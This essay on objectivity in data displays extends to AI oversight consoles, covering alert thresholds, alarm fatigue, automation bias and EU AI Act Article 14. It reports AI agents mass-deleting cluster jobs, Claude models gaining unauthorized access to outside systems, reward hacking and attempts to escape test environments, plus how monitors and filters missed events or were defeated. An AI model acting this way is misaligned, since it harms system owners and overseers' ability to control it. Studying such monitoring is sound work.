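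Public dashboards often make a similar reduction. Michigan's state website showed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each metric. Another click brought up the yearly trend and a source, but little about how the figures were derived. Whoever assigns the thumb has to decide which direction is progress. If house prices rose, for example, homeowners would want a thumbs-up and first-time buyers a thumbs-down.

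Mattern also describes a control room that Chile's government built in the early 1970s to manage the economy. Officials pressed buttons on their armrests to call up charts on what looked like modern flat screens. The charts were slides that people had made by hand, shown by projectors behind the walls. A public tracker can similarly hide the work of staff who score AI models by hand or write the rubrics for automatic judges.

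Her biggest worry is that officials will act on the screen alone. She quotes the writer Adam Greenfield, who imagines a mayor seeing that fires and poverty occur in the same neighborhoods and deciding to clear out the poor. That mayor would be mistaking correlation for cause, and could make the same mistake with a printed report. But a dashboard may make it more tempting, because it shows the two patterns side by side without the history of either.

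The Dublin Dashboard is unusual because some of its builders became its critics. The site opened in 2014 and combined live and historical data about the city from the council, national statistics and other sources. Two of its builders, Rob Kitchin and Gavin McArdle, later wrote *The praxis and politics of building urban dashboards* (2016) with Sophia Maalsen, drawing on observation and the project's archived correspondence. They concluded that budgets, existing technology and relations between institutions had shaped the site, and that building it had in turn affected those institutions. They thought developers should acknowledge these politics instead of treating a dashboard as a purely technical project.

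Kitchin still saw value in dashboards. Mattern quotes other work in which Kitchin and his colleagues warn that a city's chosen indicators "become normalized" as the way to judge its government. In the same work, they describe dashboards as an "evidence base far superior to anecdote", a comparative claim that is compatible with the warning.

The mud metaphor has a weakness, because a mud shield helps a driver see the road by keeping mud out of her eyes. A critic who shows that a display leaves something out therefore still has to show that the missing thing would have helped someone.

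### The weak claim and the strong claim

None of these authors sets out the whole case as a single argument, but their points fit together like this:

1. Nobody can make a display without choosing what to measure, which results to include, what to compare them with and how to draw them.
2. The data do not settle all of these choices, so several different displays can match the data equally well.
3. Those displays answer different questions, and each serves some purposes better than others.
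4. Therefore every display embodies choices that serve some purposes better than others.
5. No standard apart from those purposes can rank one display above another.
6. Therefore no display is more objective than another.

Step 4, the weak claim, depends only on steps 1 to 3. Step 6, the strong claim, also depends on step 5.

The first two steps are hard to deny, although the data fully determine some choices. Once OpenAI had decided that bar height would represent the coding score, the score of 69.1 determined how tall to draw that bar. Step 3 holds often but not always. Suppose a rival to Mistral Large 4 scored 30 in knowledge work, 30 in coding, 20 in science and 22 in the general category. Its average would be 25.5, just behind Mistral's 26.0. If coding counted double, the rival would lead by 26.4 to 24.6. Both rankings would follow correctly from the same eight scores, and a team buying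 a coding assistant would have good reason to prefer the second.

But if the rival had won all four categories, no set of positive weights could have put Mistral ahead. The weights would still affect the size of the gap, and critics could still object to the choice of tests, but they couldn't say that the weighting decided the winner. The weak claim therefore matters more for some displays than for others, and people can check how much it matters for each one.

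The strong claim fails at step 5. Fidelity is a standard that does not depend on anyone's purpose. Even where purposes matter, a reader can rank two displays that serve the same one, and sometimes one display serves nearly everyone better. With a table of Mistral's four category scores, readers can work out the average and then apply their own weights, but they can do neither with the single figure of 26.0. The table takes longer to read, which is a real drawback on a monitoring console but a minor one on a public tracker.

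"No display is objective" can mean that no display is perfectly objective or that none is more objective than another. This ambiguity makes it easy to mistake the weak claim for the strong one. The strong claim doesn't follow, because displays can differ in objectivity without any being perfect, as rulers differ in straightness.

### Objections to each claim

Many people find the weak claim too obvious to matter, since a chart made without any choices would be as large and complicated as the world. Pingel similarly holds that maps leave things out "only in a trivial sense". Haraway partly agreed, writing that showing bias in science had "proved too easy anyhow".

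The general claim that no display is neutral may be trivial, but particular omissions can matter a great deal. Correll reproduces two maps from a Nazi campaign to resettle ethnic Germans in conquered Polish territory. One includes only a passing mention that the authorities would move out the Polish and Jewish people already living there, and the other omits this entirely. Neither shows the old borders of Poland. It would be grotesque to defend these maps by saying that every map leaves something out, because the omission concealed what the campaign did to its victims. The general claim gives people a reason to look for what a display omits and whom the omission helps, but repeating it without looking is not criticism.

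The strong claim, that no display is more objective than another, has a worse problem because it leaves no basis for calling a chart misleading. It implies that OpenAI did not improve its GPT-5 chart by correcting the deception rate.

An appeal to convention does not rescue the strong claim. A defender might answer that the chart broke an agreement between readers and designers that labels should match measurements, and that no truth outside that agreement is necessary. This explains the complaint, but it concedes that charts that keep to the agreement are better than charts that break it, which contradicts the claim. The rate at which GPT-5 deceived users in OpenAI's tests also did not depend on a convention.

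Critics could also object to a misleading chart because it harms people, and many care more about harm than about accuracy. This objection still depends on facts. Correll's objection to the resettlement maps, for example, works only because Poles and Jews did live on that land.

Few major authors, if any, seem to hold the strong claim. Saharan and colleagues quote a paper's statement that "there is no such thing as dispassionate or objective data analysis", but that sentence rules out only perfect detachment and does not compare one analysis with another. Haraway rejected the strong claim outright. She called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and considered it another version of the god trick, because if all positions are equally good, nobody has to answer for their own.

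### A more demanding objectivity

Haraway wanted to keep the word "objectivity" and change what it requires. She hoped to combine the view that all knowledge has a history with a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of the real world. She wrote that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Someone who states where they are looking from helps others find the blind spots and add what they can see from elsewhere. Haraway expected people with little power to be especially good at noticing when an authority claims to see everything, but she warned against romanticizing them, because their views also need critical examination.

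Sandra Harding, an American philosopher of science, argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak, whereas other critics had found it too strict. Standard scientific methods are good at catching one researcher's private bias, because colleagues who do not share it will notice, but bad at catching a bias that the whole research community shares.

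Suppose a face detection system is right for 99 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 70 percent of darker-skinned ones, and nine-tenths of the faces in the test set are lighter-skinned. Its overall score is 96.1 percent. Other laboratories can repeat the test carefully and publish every rule beforehand, and they will still get about 96.1 percent. To discover the problem, someone has to measure the system's accuracy on darker-skinned faces separately.

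Harding recommends starting with the questions that arise in the lives of people a society pushes to its margins. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which freed men in powerful positions to concentrate on abstract work. Those men tended to see the care as natural, so it didn't occur to them to study it as labor. Anyone, including a man, can begin from women's lives and ask who does this work and how it affects the economy. Harding says this starting point is necessary for the greatest objectivity but not sufficient, so the answers still need evidence.

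Harding separates objectivity from neutrality more sharply than Pingel does. In *Strong objectivity* (1995), she argues that neutrality can be an obstacle to objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a field from the beginning. A researcher who tries to stay neutral may then treat the field's assumptions as neutral and any challenge to them as political. Harding does not defend bias, and in the popular essay *The myth of pure science* she writes that "nobody wants biased research".

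Correll observed in 2018 that much of the prominent work on visualizing machine learning was for experts, which helped the people who build models more than the people those models turn down for a loan or parole. A developer's screen might show that a lending model predicts defaults accurately, but a rejected applicant would want to know how often the model turns away people who would have repaid, and what they could do about being rejected. Adding that error rate would make the display more informative for the bank and its regulator too.

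Harding's advice is more useful for finding missing questions than for choosing among them. An AI tracker could start from the concerns of people who speak minority languages, workers whom a model might replace, or patients receiving automated advice, and it would need different tests for each. Her theory gives no formula for weighting the results. Researchers would also have to check, field by field, how often starting from the concerns of marginalized groups gives a less distorted picture. Harding's examples come from biology and the social sciences, where sexist assumptions had gone unnoticed for a long time, and a test of whether code runs may contain fewer hidden assumptions.

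### What working designers think

Two recent interview studies suggest that experienced practitioners accept the weak claim and still rely on some idea of objectivity, much as Dhawka and Dasgupta found. Zhang, Jenkinson and Garrison (2025), in *Deconstructing Implicit Beliefs in Visual Data Journalism*, interviewed 17 visual data journalists from newsrooms on six continents, nine of them in North America. One journalist compared working with data to sculpting a malleable material. Another, a trained illustrator, said colleagues worried that drawings might look invented but accepted maps made from measurements as "real". A third was willing to lead with a striking outlier, but only with a "massive dataset" behind it.

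Zhang and colleagues used a method from literary criticism that searches for contradictions, and found that the journalists shaped their data subjectively but treated data as objective truth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that objectivity is partly a ritual that protects journalists from criticism and lawsuits, which leaves them freer to be creative. That may be true, but the rule about outliers doesn't look like a contradiction, because a journalist can choose a case that will interest readers while still letting the dataset limit what the story implies about everyone else.

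A newsroom director in the same study described a country where data on race, imprisonment and sexual violence were not public, so the newsroom gathered its own with the help of migrant workers and other communities. This supports D'Ignazio and Klein's argument that power affects which data exist. The director's team had a political aim, but it also made sure every data point had a source. About half of the study's 17 participants came from the researchers' own network. Most were not responsible for collecting or preparing data, so the study provides less evidence about choices at that stage.

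For *Charting the Moral Universe*, Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) interviewed 20 designers, researchers, journalists and artists with an average of 19 years of experience. They identified 68 values and counted the interviews in which each appeared. The situated nature of knowledge came up in 19 interviews, honesty in 18, objectivity in 11 and neutrality in 7. The counts do not measure support, because an interviewee could bring up objectivity to criticize it. The team looked for people known for work on data ethics or for high-stakes projects, who are more likely than most designers to have read Haraway or her followers.

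The participants' comments are more informative than the counts. One said "I aspire to disappear" when making a chart, but also said "I'm still biased, and I know it". Another argued that visualization is always rhetorical, though more so in some settings than in others. Prock and colleagues concluded that designers aim for objectivity without expecting to reach it. The participants criticized colleagues who accept a dataset as objective without question, as well as those who start with a story and bend the data to fit. At least two had walked away from consulting jobs because of the latter practice.

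## The case for judging monitoring displays by what operators do

Control room designers have mostly stayed out of the argument about whether displays can be neutral. Engineers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treat a display as equipment and judge a monitoring console by whether trained people can use it to notice faults and correct them in time. A console that doesn't allow this is bad even if every number on it is right. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of AI monitoring as detecting worrying behavior and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review.

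This standard suits a console better than a public chart because people use the two so differently:

- The designer of a console knows who will read it. A public tracker may attract buyers, officials and students with different questions.
- Operators have training, so a console can use codes that would baffle a stranger.
- The same people read it shift after shift and learn its quirks, including which alarms they can usually ignore.
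- Operators often find out later whether an alarm was real.
- Operators have to act on what they see, if only by deciding that an alarm needs no response.

Because of these differences, researchers can test a console by putting a crew in a simulator, introducing a fault and timing the response. A newspaper graphic has no equivalent test because its readers have no single correct response to make. Appearance also matters less on this view, since a plain text log could pass the test and a room full of screens in the control-room style that Mattern describes could fail it.

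### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications that it hadn't.

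They also worried that the system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if they had not reduced it, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The light had fidelity, since it correctly showed whether the signal had gone out, and it favored nobody's interests. But the crew needed to know the valve's position. A more careful label, such as "close signal sent", would have prevented the misunderstanding without telling them that position. Critics of neutrality can point out that someone chose what the light would measure, but the same would be true of a light that measured the valve's position. Only the operators' task explains why measuring the position would have been the better choice.

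The commission found other faults in the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and readings on several instruments went off the scale. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action.

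The commission also blamed training, procedures and management, so the accident does not show that a better light would have saved the reactor. Operators also do not necessarily learn from outcomes. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at 9 percent power and suffered no serious damage. The manufacturer and the federal regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

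AI monitoring has had a failure much like the valve light. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes how traffic from outside workers who rate the models' answers ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so an empty log for these roughly 133 million exchanges meant only that flags weren't being recorded. Anthropic later reviewed stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

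### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente, an engineer in the United States, and Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, developed a general approach to such problems. Operators of a complex plant cannot directly see the properties that matter to their goals, and designers had usually responded by giving each sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen called this a "rote instrument" approach. They wanted "smart instruments" that show the relationships an operator needs to control.

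Suppose 10 liters flow into a water tank each minute and 10 liters flow out through the main pipe, but the water level is falling. Three separate gauges would show all three values correctly, but the operator would have to combine them to realize that the tank has a leak. A smart display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. A vertical line would mean that the flows match and the level should hold steady. If the level fell anyway, the operator would see the contradiction without doing any arithmetic.

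*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases its method on three levels at which people control a system. Skill-based control is practiced and almost automatic, like steering a car. In rule-based control, a person recognizes a familiar sign and applies a known response. Knowledge-based control means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and tiring. Under this framework, an interface should support all three levels without forcing people to think at a higher level than the task requires.

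In practice, this means letting operators act directly on the objects they see and giving each physical constraint a consistent visual cue. It also means showing the whole system, from its overall purpose down to individual parts, so that operators can reason about faults nobody anticipated. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a rule about water level in a situation where it was wrong. A display that related pressure and temperature to the boiling point of water would have given them a better chance of noticing that the rule was wrong there.

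The approach has some experimental support. In *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design on skill acquisition* (1996), Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had a small group run a simulated heating plant regularly for six months. Even after months of practice, people with a conventional display sometimes took about twice as long as usual on a routine task, while those with the ecological display were more consistent. The group was too small to show how large the benefit would be in a real control room.

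Vicente and Rasmussen's method will be harder to apply to AI models, because it relies on known constraints. Water that enters a tank must either stay there or flow out, but no comparable law connects a model's instructions with its actions. Designers would have to use looser constraints. For example, an agent cleaning up a computing cluster should normally delete only jobs that it started, so a console could show the jobs it deletes beside the jobs it started.

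### How one developer monitors its own models

Anthropic described its internal monitoring in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's employees use its models as agents that write code and run experiments. Automated monitors, also AI models, read records of this work afterward. They cover most agent activity and a small sample of other traffic, and flag about 1 percent of what they read.

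A further automated stage then filters out common kinds of false alarm, removing 95 percent of the flags from one monitor. The system summarizes the remaining flags and passes the most concerning cases to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive actions) a week. If they escalate a case, staff may reverse the agent's actions or change how the company trains its models.

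Anthropic tested the filter roughly as a human factors engineer would, by planting known cases and counting how many it passed on. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four. Five is a very small sample, and the company had not tested the whole pipeline with transcripts written to deceive it. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed.

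In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitors flagged the deletions, but the filter did not pass the flags on to researchers, probably because it prioritized signs of catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would have liked to see them. This failure would have shown up in a count of the flags that reached researchers, but not in a count of the monitors' detections.

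*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another mass deletion, by an unmonitored agent. Staff learned of it only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to check. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal agent use. The company had also installed a classifier that immediately blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

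As these cases suggest, consoles can be hard to judge by results. Failures at a power plant usually come to light sooner or later, but a model that quietly puts a flaw into code may never be caught, and then nobody counts the miss. Testing with planted failures helps, but it measures only how well people and monitors catch the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

### Why most alerts can be false on a good monitor

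Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 95 percent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful actions, misses 5, and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Staff therefore receive 10,094 alerts, of which 95, or 0.94 percent, are real.

The console could accurately report "95 percent of harmful actions caught" or "99 in 100 alerts are false" for the same monitor on the same day. The first figure is a share of harmful actions, and the second is a share of alerts. Most alerts are false even though the monitor catches most harmful actions, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

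Now suppose that staff raise the alert threshold. Detection falls to 80 percent, but only 0.1 percent of harmless actions now trigger an alert.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Reading time at 10 minutes per alert | about 1,680 hours | 180 hours |

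With the high threshold, a real alert is eight times as common among the alerts, but four times as many harmful actions get through.

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. It reported that an early scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. At that rate, a monitor that raised a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless transcripts would produce about 470 false alerts for each real incident.

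Test results can hide this problem if the test contains an unusually large share of bad behavior. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models looked for reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing the work. The models caught about 98 percent of it but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40 percent of their alerts were real. If reward hacking were a hundred times rarer and the number of honest runs stayed the same, there would be 20 real catches for every 3,000 false alarms, and less than 1 percent of alerts would be real.

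### Where to set the alert threshold

The best threshold depends on how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given the monitor's score. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, and let *M* be the extra loss from missing a harmful action instead of catching it.

If the monitor raises an alert, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the alert is wasted only if the action is harmless. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. An alert is worth raising when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

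**raise an alert if p > F ÷ (F + M)**

Suppose a false alarm wastes $10 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $10,000. An alert is then worth reading if the chance that it is real exceeds 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.1 percent, so even alerts that are almost certainly false can be worth reading. If a miss costs only $500, the chance must exceed about 2 percent, and the average alert in the low-threshold column of the table is not worth reading.

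The same reasoning applies to choosing between the two columns. The low threshold catches 15 more harmful actions but produces about 9,000 more false alerts, so it is the better choice if missing one harmful action is worse than raising about 600 false alerts.

The rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but the thousandth in a week probably does more than the first because it takes attention from something else. Many teams also have a fixed number of reviewers. If they can read only 50 cases a week, that limit sets the threshold. The company's hiring budget then implicitly determines how much weight a miss gets, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

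### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It should take much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal dose than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

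Rudner's argument applies even to a monitor whose scores are exactly right as probabilities. Suppose exactly 1 in 200 of the actions it scores at 0.5 percent turn out to be harmful, the console displays every score faithfully, and the company published its method in advance. Someone still has to decide whether a 0.5 percent chance of harm is worth waking an engineer at night. That decision depends on *F* and *M* as well as the score, and different people may put very different values on them.

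False alarms and misses may also harm different people. False alarms cost the developer money in salaries and delay its work, while a miss may mostly harm the owner of a system that the developer's agent breaks into. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set the alarm threshold too high for everyone else.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A console could similarly list every action with its score and set no threshold, but nobody can read a million scores. Even if the list were sorted by score, reviewers would still have to choose where to stop, which amounts to setting a threshold.

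In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that people make similar judgments before anyone calculates a probability. One of her cases is a set of rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Expert pathologists examined the same slides at different times and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Calling borderline slides cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, while calling them healthy risks making it look safer. People who label transcripts to train or test an AI monitor face the same choice when an agent's action is borderline. Their decisions affect the scores, so even a console without a threshold reflects some of their values.

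Douglas argued that values help decide how much evidence is enough but cannot replace evidence. Her account supports the weak claim that every display embodies choices, but not the strong claim that no display is more objective than another. Two people who disagree about how much evidence should trigger an alarm can still agree that one monitor catches more harmful actions than another at the same rate of false alarms.

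### Alarm fatigue

Experience with alarms in other fields suggests that reviewers don't check every alert equally well, although the cost calculation assumes they do. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm was not in itself a sign of anything unusual.

The problem of excessive alarms is best documented in hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but the audible ones still averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms they checked, 88.8 percent were false.

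Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of care for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015). They found that 87 percent of alarms in the intensive care unit, and 99 percent on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had dealt with in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This finding is consistent with alarm fatigue but does not prove it, because nurses may have been busier during those hours for other reasons.

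*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted students during a demanding task. The alarms were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when 25 percent of alarms were real, they answered roughly 25 percent of them. If reviewers behaved this way with alerts that are real 1 percent of the time, they would ignore nearly all of them.

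People also miss rare things they are actively looking for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target object. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when a hundredth did.

These miss rates would change the comparison between the two thresholds. With the low threshold, about 1 in 100 alerts is real, and reviewers who missed 30 percent of the real ones would recognize about 66 of the 95. With the high threshold, about 7 in 100 are real, and reviewers who missed 16 percent would recognize about 67 of the 80. The more sensitive setting would lose its advantage, even though reviewers would spend over nine times as long reading its alerts. The exact figures mean little, because searching images is quite different from reading an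 agent's transcript. But the example shows why a monitor's detection rate is not enough to judge a console, and why engineers need to test the monitor and its reviewers together.

Something like this has already happened in AI development. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments for tasks that a model could pass by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was making environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say whether tiredness or unclear criteria caused the mistakes. It then tightened the rules for dismissing a flag, which should reduce wrong dismissals but will probably slow each review.

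### Automation bias and Article 14

Operators can also trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to overlook problems because the aid did not flag them, or to follow the aid's advice when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. All the students could see accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it.

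Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The radiologists may have been less careful than they would be in a real clinic, where a missed cancer would have consequences.

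Consoles are hard to design because reducing alarm fatigue may worsen automation bias. Fewer false alarms make people more willing to respond to an alert, but may also make them less likely to look for trouble when there is no alert. A console that shows only what a monitor has flagged gives operators no independent evidence, like the students' gauges, for catching what the monitor misses.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with this directly. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

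- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

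Most of this list describes what an overseer can do, so Article 14 is closer to the human factors view than to a demand for neutral displays. But on automation bias, it requires only that providers enable overseers to stay aware of it, which may not help much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate and does not require a test with real operators, so a provider could supply a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time.

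The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed it, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A coding agent that a developer uses on its own computers would not usually count as high-risk, so a company with monitoring like Anthropic's mostly decides for itself how well its reviewers need to perform.

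## Whether display choices change what readers conclude

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret a system's output correctly, but how a designer displays it may affect whether they do. Researchers have tested this by giving different people the same numbers in different forms and comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions differ, there is a framing effect, and the design choices that critics point to have practical consequences; otherwise, those choices matter less.

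None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI models. Most participants were members of the public, who judged charts about subjects such as water supplies, refugees and birds. The results show which effects exist in ordinary readers and roughly how large they are, but applying them to oversight staff requires some argument.

### Axes that start above zero

Designers often truncate a chart's vertical axis by starting it above zero. This exaggerates the differences between bars, an effect the lie factor measures. Unlike the faulty GPT-5 launch charts, a truncated chart can still have bars that match its labeled axis, so a careful reader can recover the true values.

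Pandey and colleagues' *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015) tested truncation and three other distortions on online workers. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, repeated the truncation test with an analysis plan registered in advance. They showed people a bar chart of access to safe drinking water in two fictional towns and asked them to rate how much better off one town was, from 1 ("slightly better") to 5 ("substantially better"). Each of the four groups had 75 people, and two groups had to switch between the full and truncated versions before answering.

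| What people saw | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Full axis only | 1.61 |
| Truncated axis only | 2.81 |
| Full axis first, then truncated | 2.12 |
| Truncated axis first, then full | 1.88 |

Seeing only the truncated chart raised the average rating by 1.2 points, and a quarter of the people in that group chose the highest rating. Ratings were lower when people saw both versions, in either order, but the reduction was statistically clear only for those who saw the truncated one first. Ritchie and colleagues had expected the opposite order to lower ratings more. Their estimates agree with those from the original experiment, but everyone judged the same small difference between two towns, so the study can't show how the effect varies with the data.

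*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) used a wider range of charts. Forty online participants each rated 48 charts in which values rose or fell by 12.5 or 25 percent, with axes that started at 0, 25 or 50 percent. The more of the axis a chart left out, the larger or faster the change seemed. Starting at 25 percent instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. This is much less than the 1.2 points in the water experiment, perhaps because these participants saw many charts with different axes and could notice the pattern. Nearly half of them mentioned the axes in their comments afterward.

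Many design guides permit truncated axes in line charts, on the theory that readers judge a line by its position or slope, not its length. Correll and colleagues found no significant difference between bars and lines in the effect of truncation. But they don't conclude that every axis should start at zero. They reproduce a magazine's temperature chart whose axis started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made a warming trend almost invisible.

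One experiment, *Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict these results. In it, 247 American adults saw a line chart showing that a fictional bird had become about 16 percent more common in Denmark. The vertical axis started either at zero or just below the data, and the accompanying story described the bird as either endangered or an invasive pest. Participants rated the trend from very bad to very good and estimated the size of the increase.

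The story changed the ratings by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. In a simple analysis, truncation changed the ratings by 0.25 points and raised estimates of the increase by about 9 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, but neither remained so once the researchers added each person's graph literacy, measured by a four-question test, to the analysis. They concluded that misleading charts may fool people less than experts fear.

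That conclusion is too strong, because the effects of truncation did not shrink. In the larger analysis, the effect can vary with literacy, so the reported figure for truncation is the estimated effect on someone who answered no questions correctly. At the average score of about 1.7, the published coefficients imply that truncation changed ratings by 0.26 points and estimates by 9.1 percentage points, almost the same as before. The study does establish that the story mattered far more than the axis to whether people thought the trend was good or bad. This is unsurprising, since a growing bird population is good news if the species is endangered and bad news if it is invasive.

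Long and Kay (2024) provide a more persuasive partial exception. They found that truncation had little or no effect when people compared bars or estimated the difference between them. Truncation seems to affect how large a difference feels more reliably than it affects the numbers people report, though it can also affect numerical estimates, as in the bird experiment.

### Whether cues, teaching and expertise help

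In a second experiment, Correll and colleagues tested whether making the truncation visible would remedy its effect, and found no clear evidence that it did. They had 32 people rate ordinary truncated bar charts and two alternatives, one with a visible break in the axis and the bars, and one with bars that faded out at the bottom to suggest that they continued below the chart. The overall difference among the three designs was borderline significant, and follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two of them.

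A third experiment tested whether the effect occurred because people weren't reading the axis. The 25 participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating each chart. They estimated the change about equally accurately at different levels of truncation, but still rated it as more severe when the axis left more out. Someone can therefore know that two scores differ by 12 points and still be impressed by the difference because the gap fills the chart. Printing exact scores above the bars would probably not remove the effect, since reading them takes less attention than typing them in, though the researchers didn't test printed labels.

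Teaching people about truncated axes has mixed results. In five studies, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019, *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*) found that truncation still made differences look larger after people had learned about it. Overall, 83.5 percent of participants rated differences as larger when the axis was truncated. That figure is far too high to be chance, but it overstates how many people truncation influenced, because perhaps half would have given larger ratings through random variation even if truncation had no effect.

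*Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a survey of 130 vocational students, is more encouraging. Showing students corrected versions of misleading charts reduced the effect, and the students were then less misled by new charts of the same type. The two results are compatible, because teaching can weaken an effect without eliminating it.

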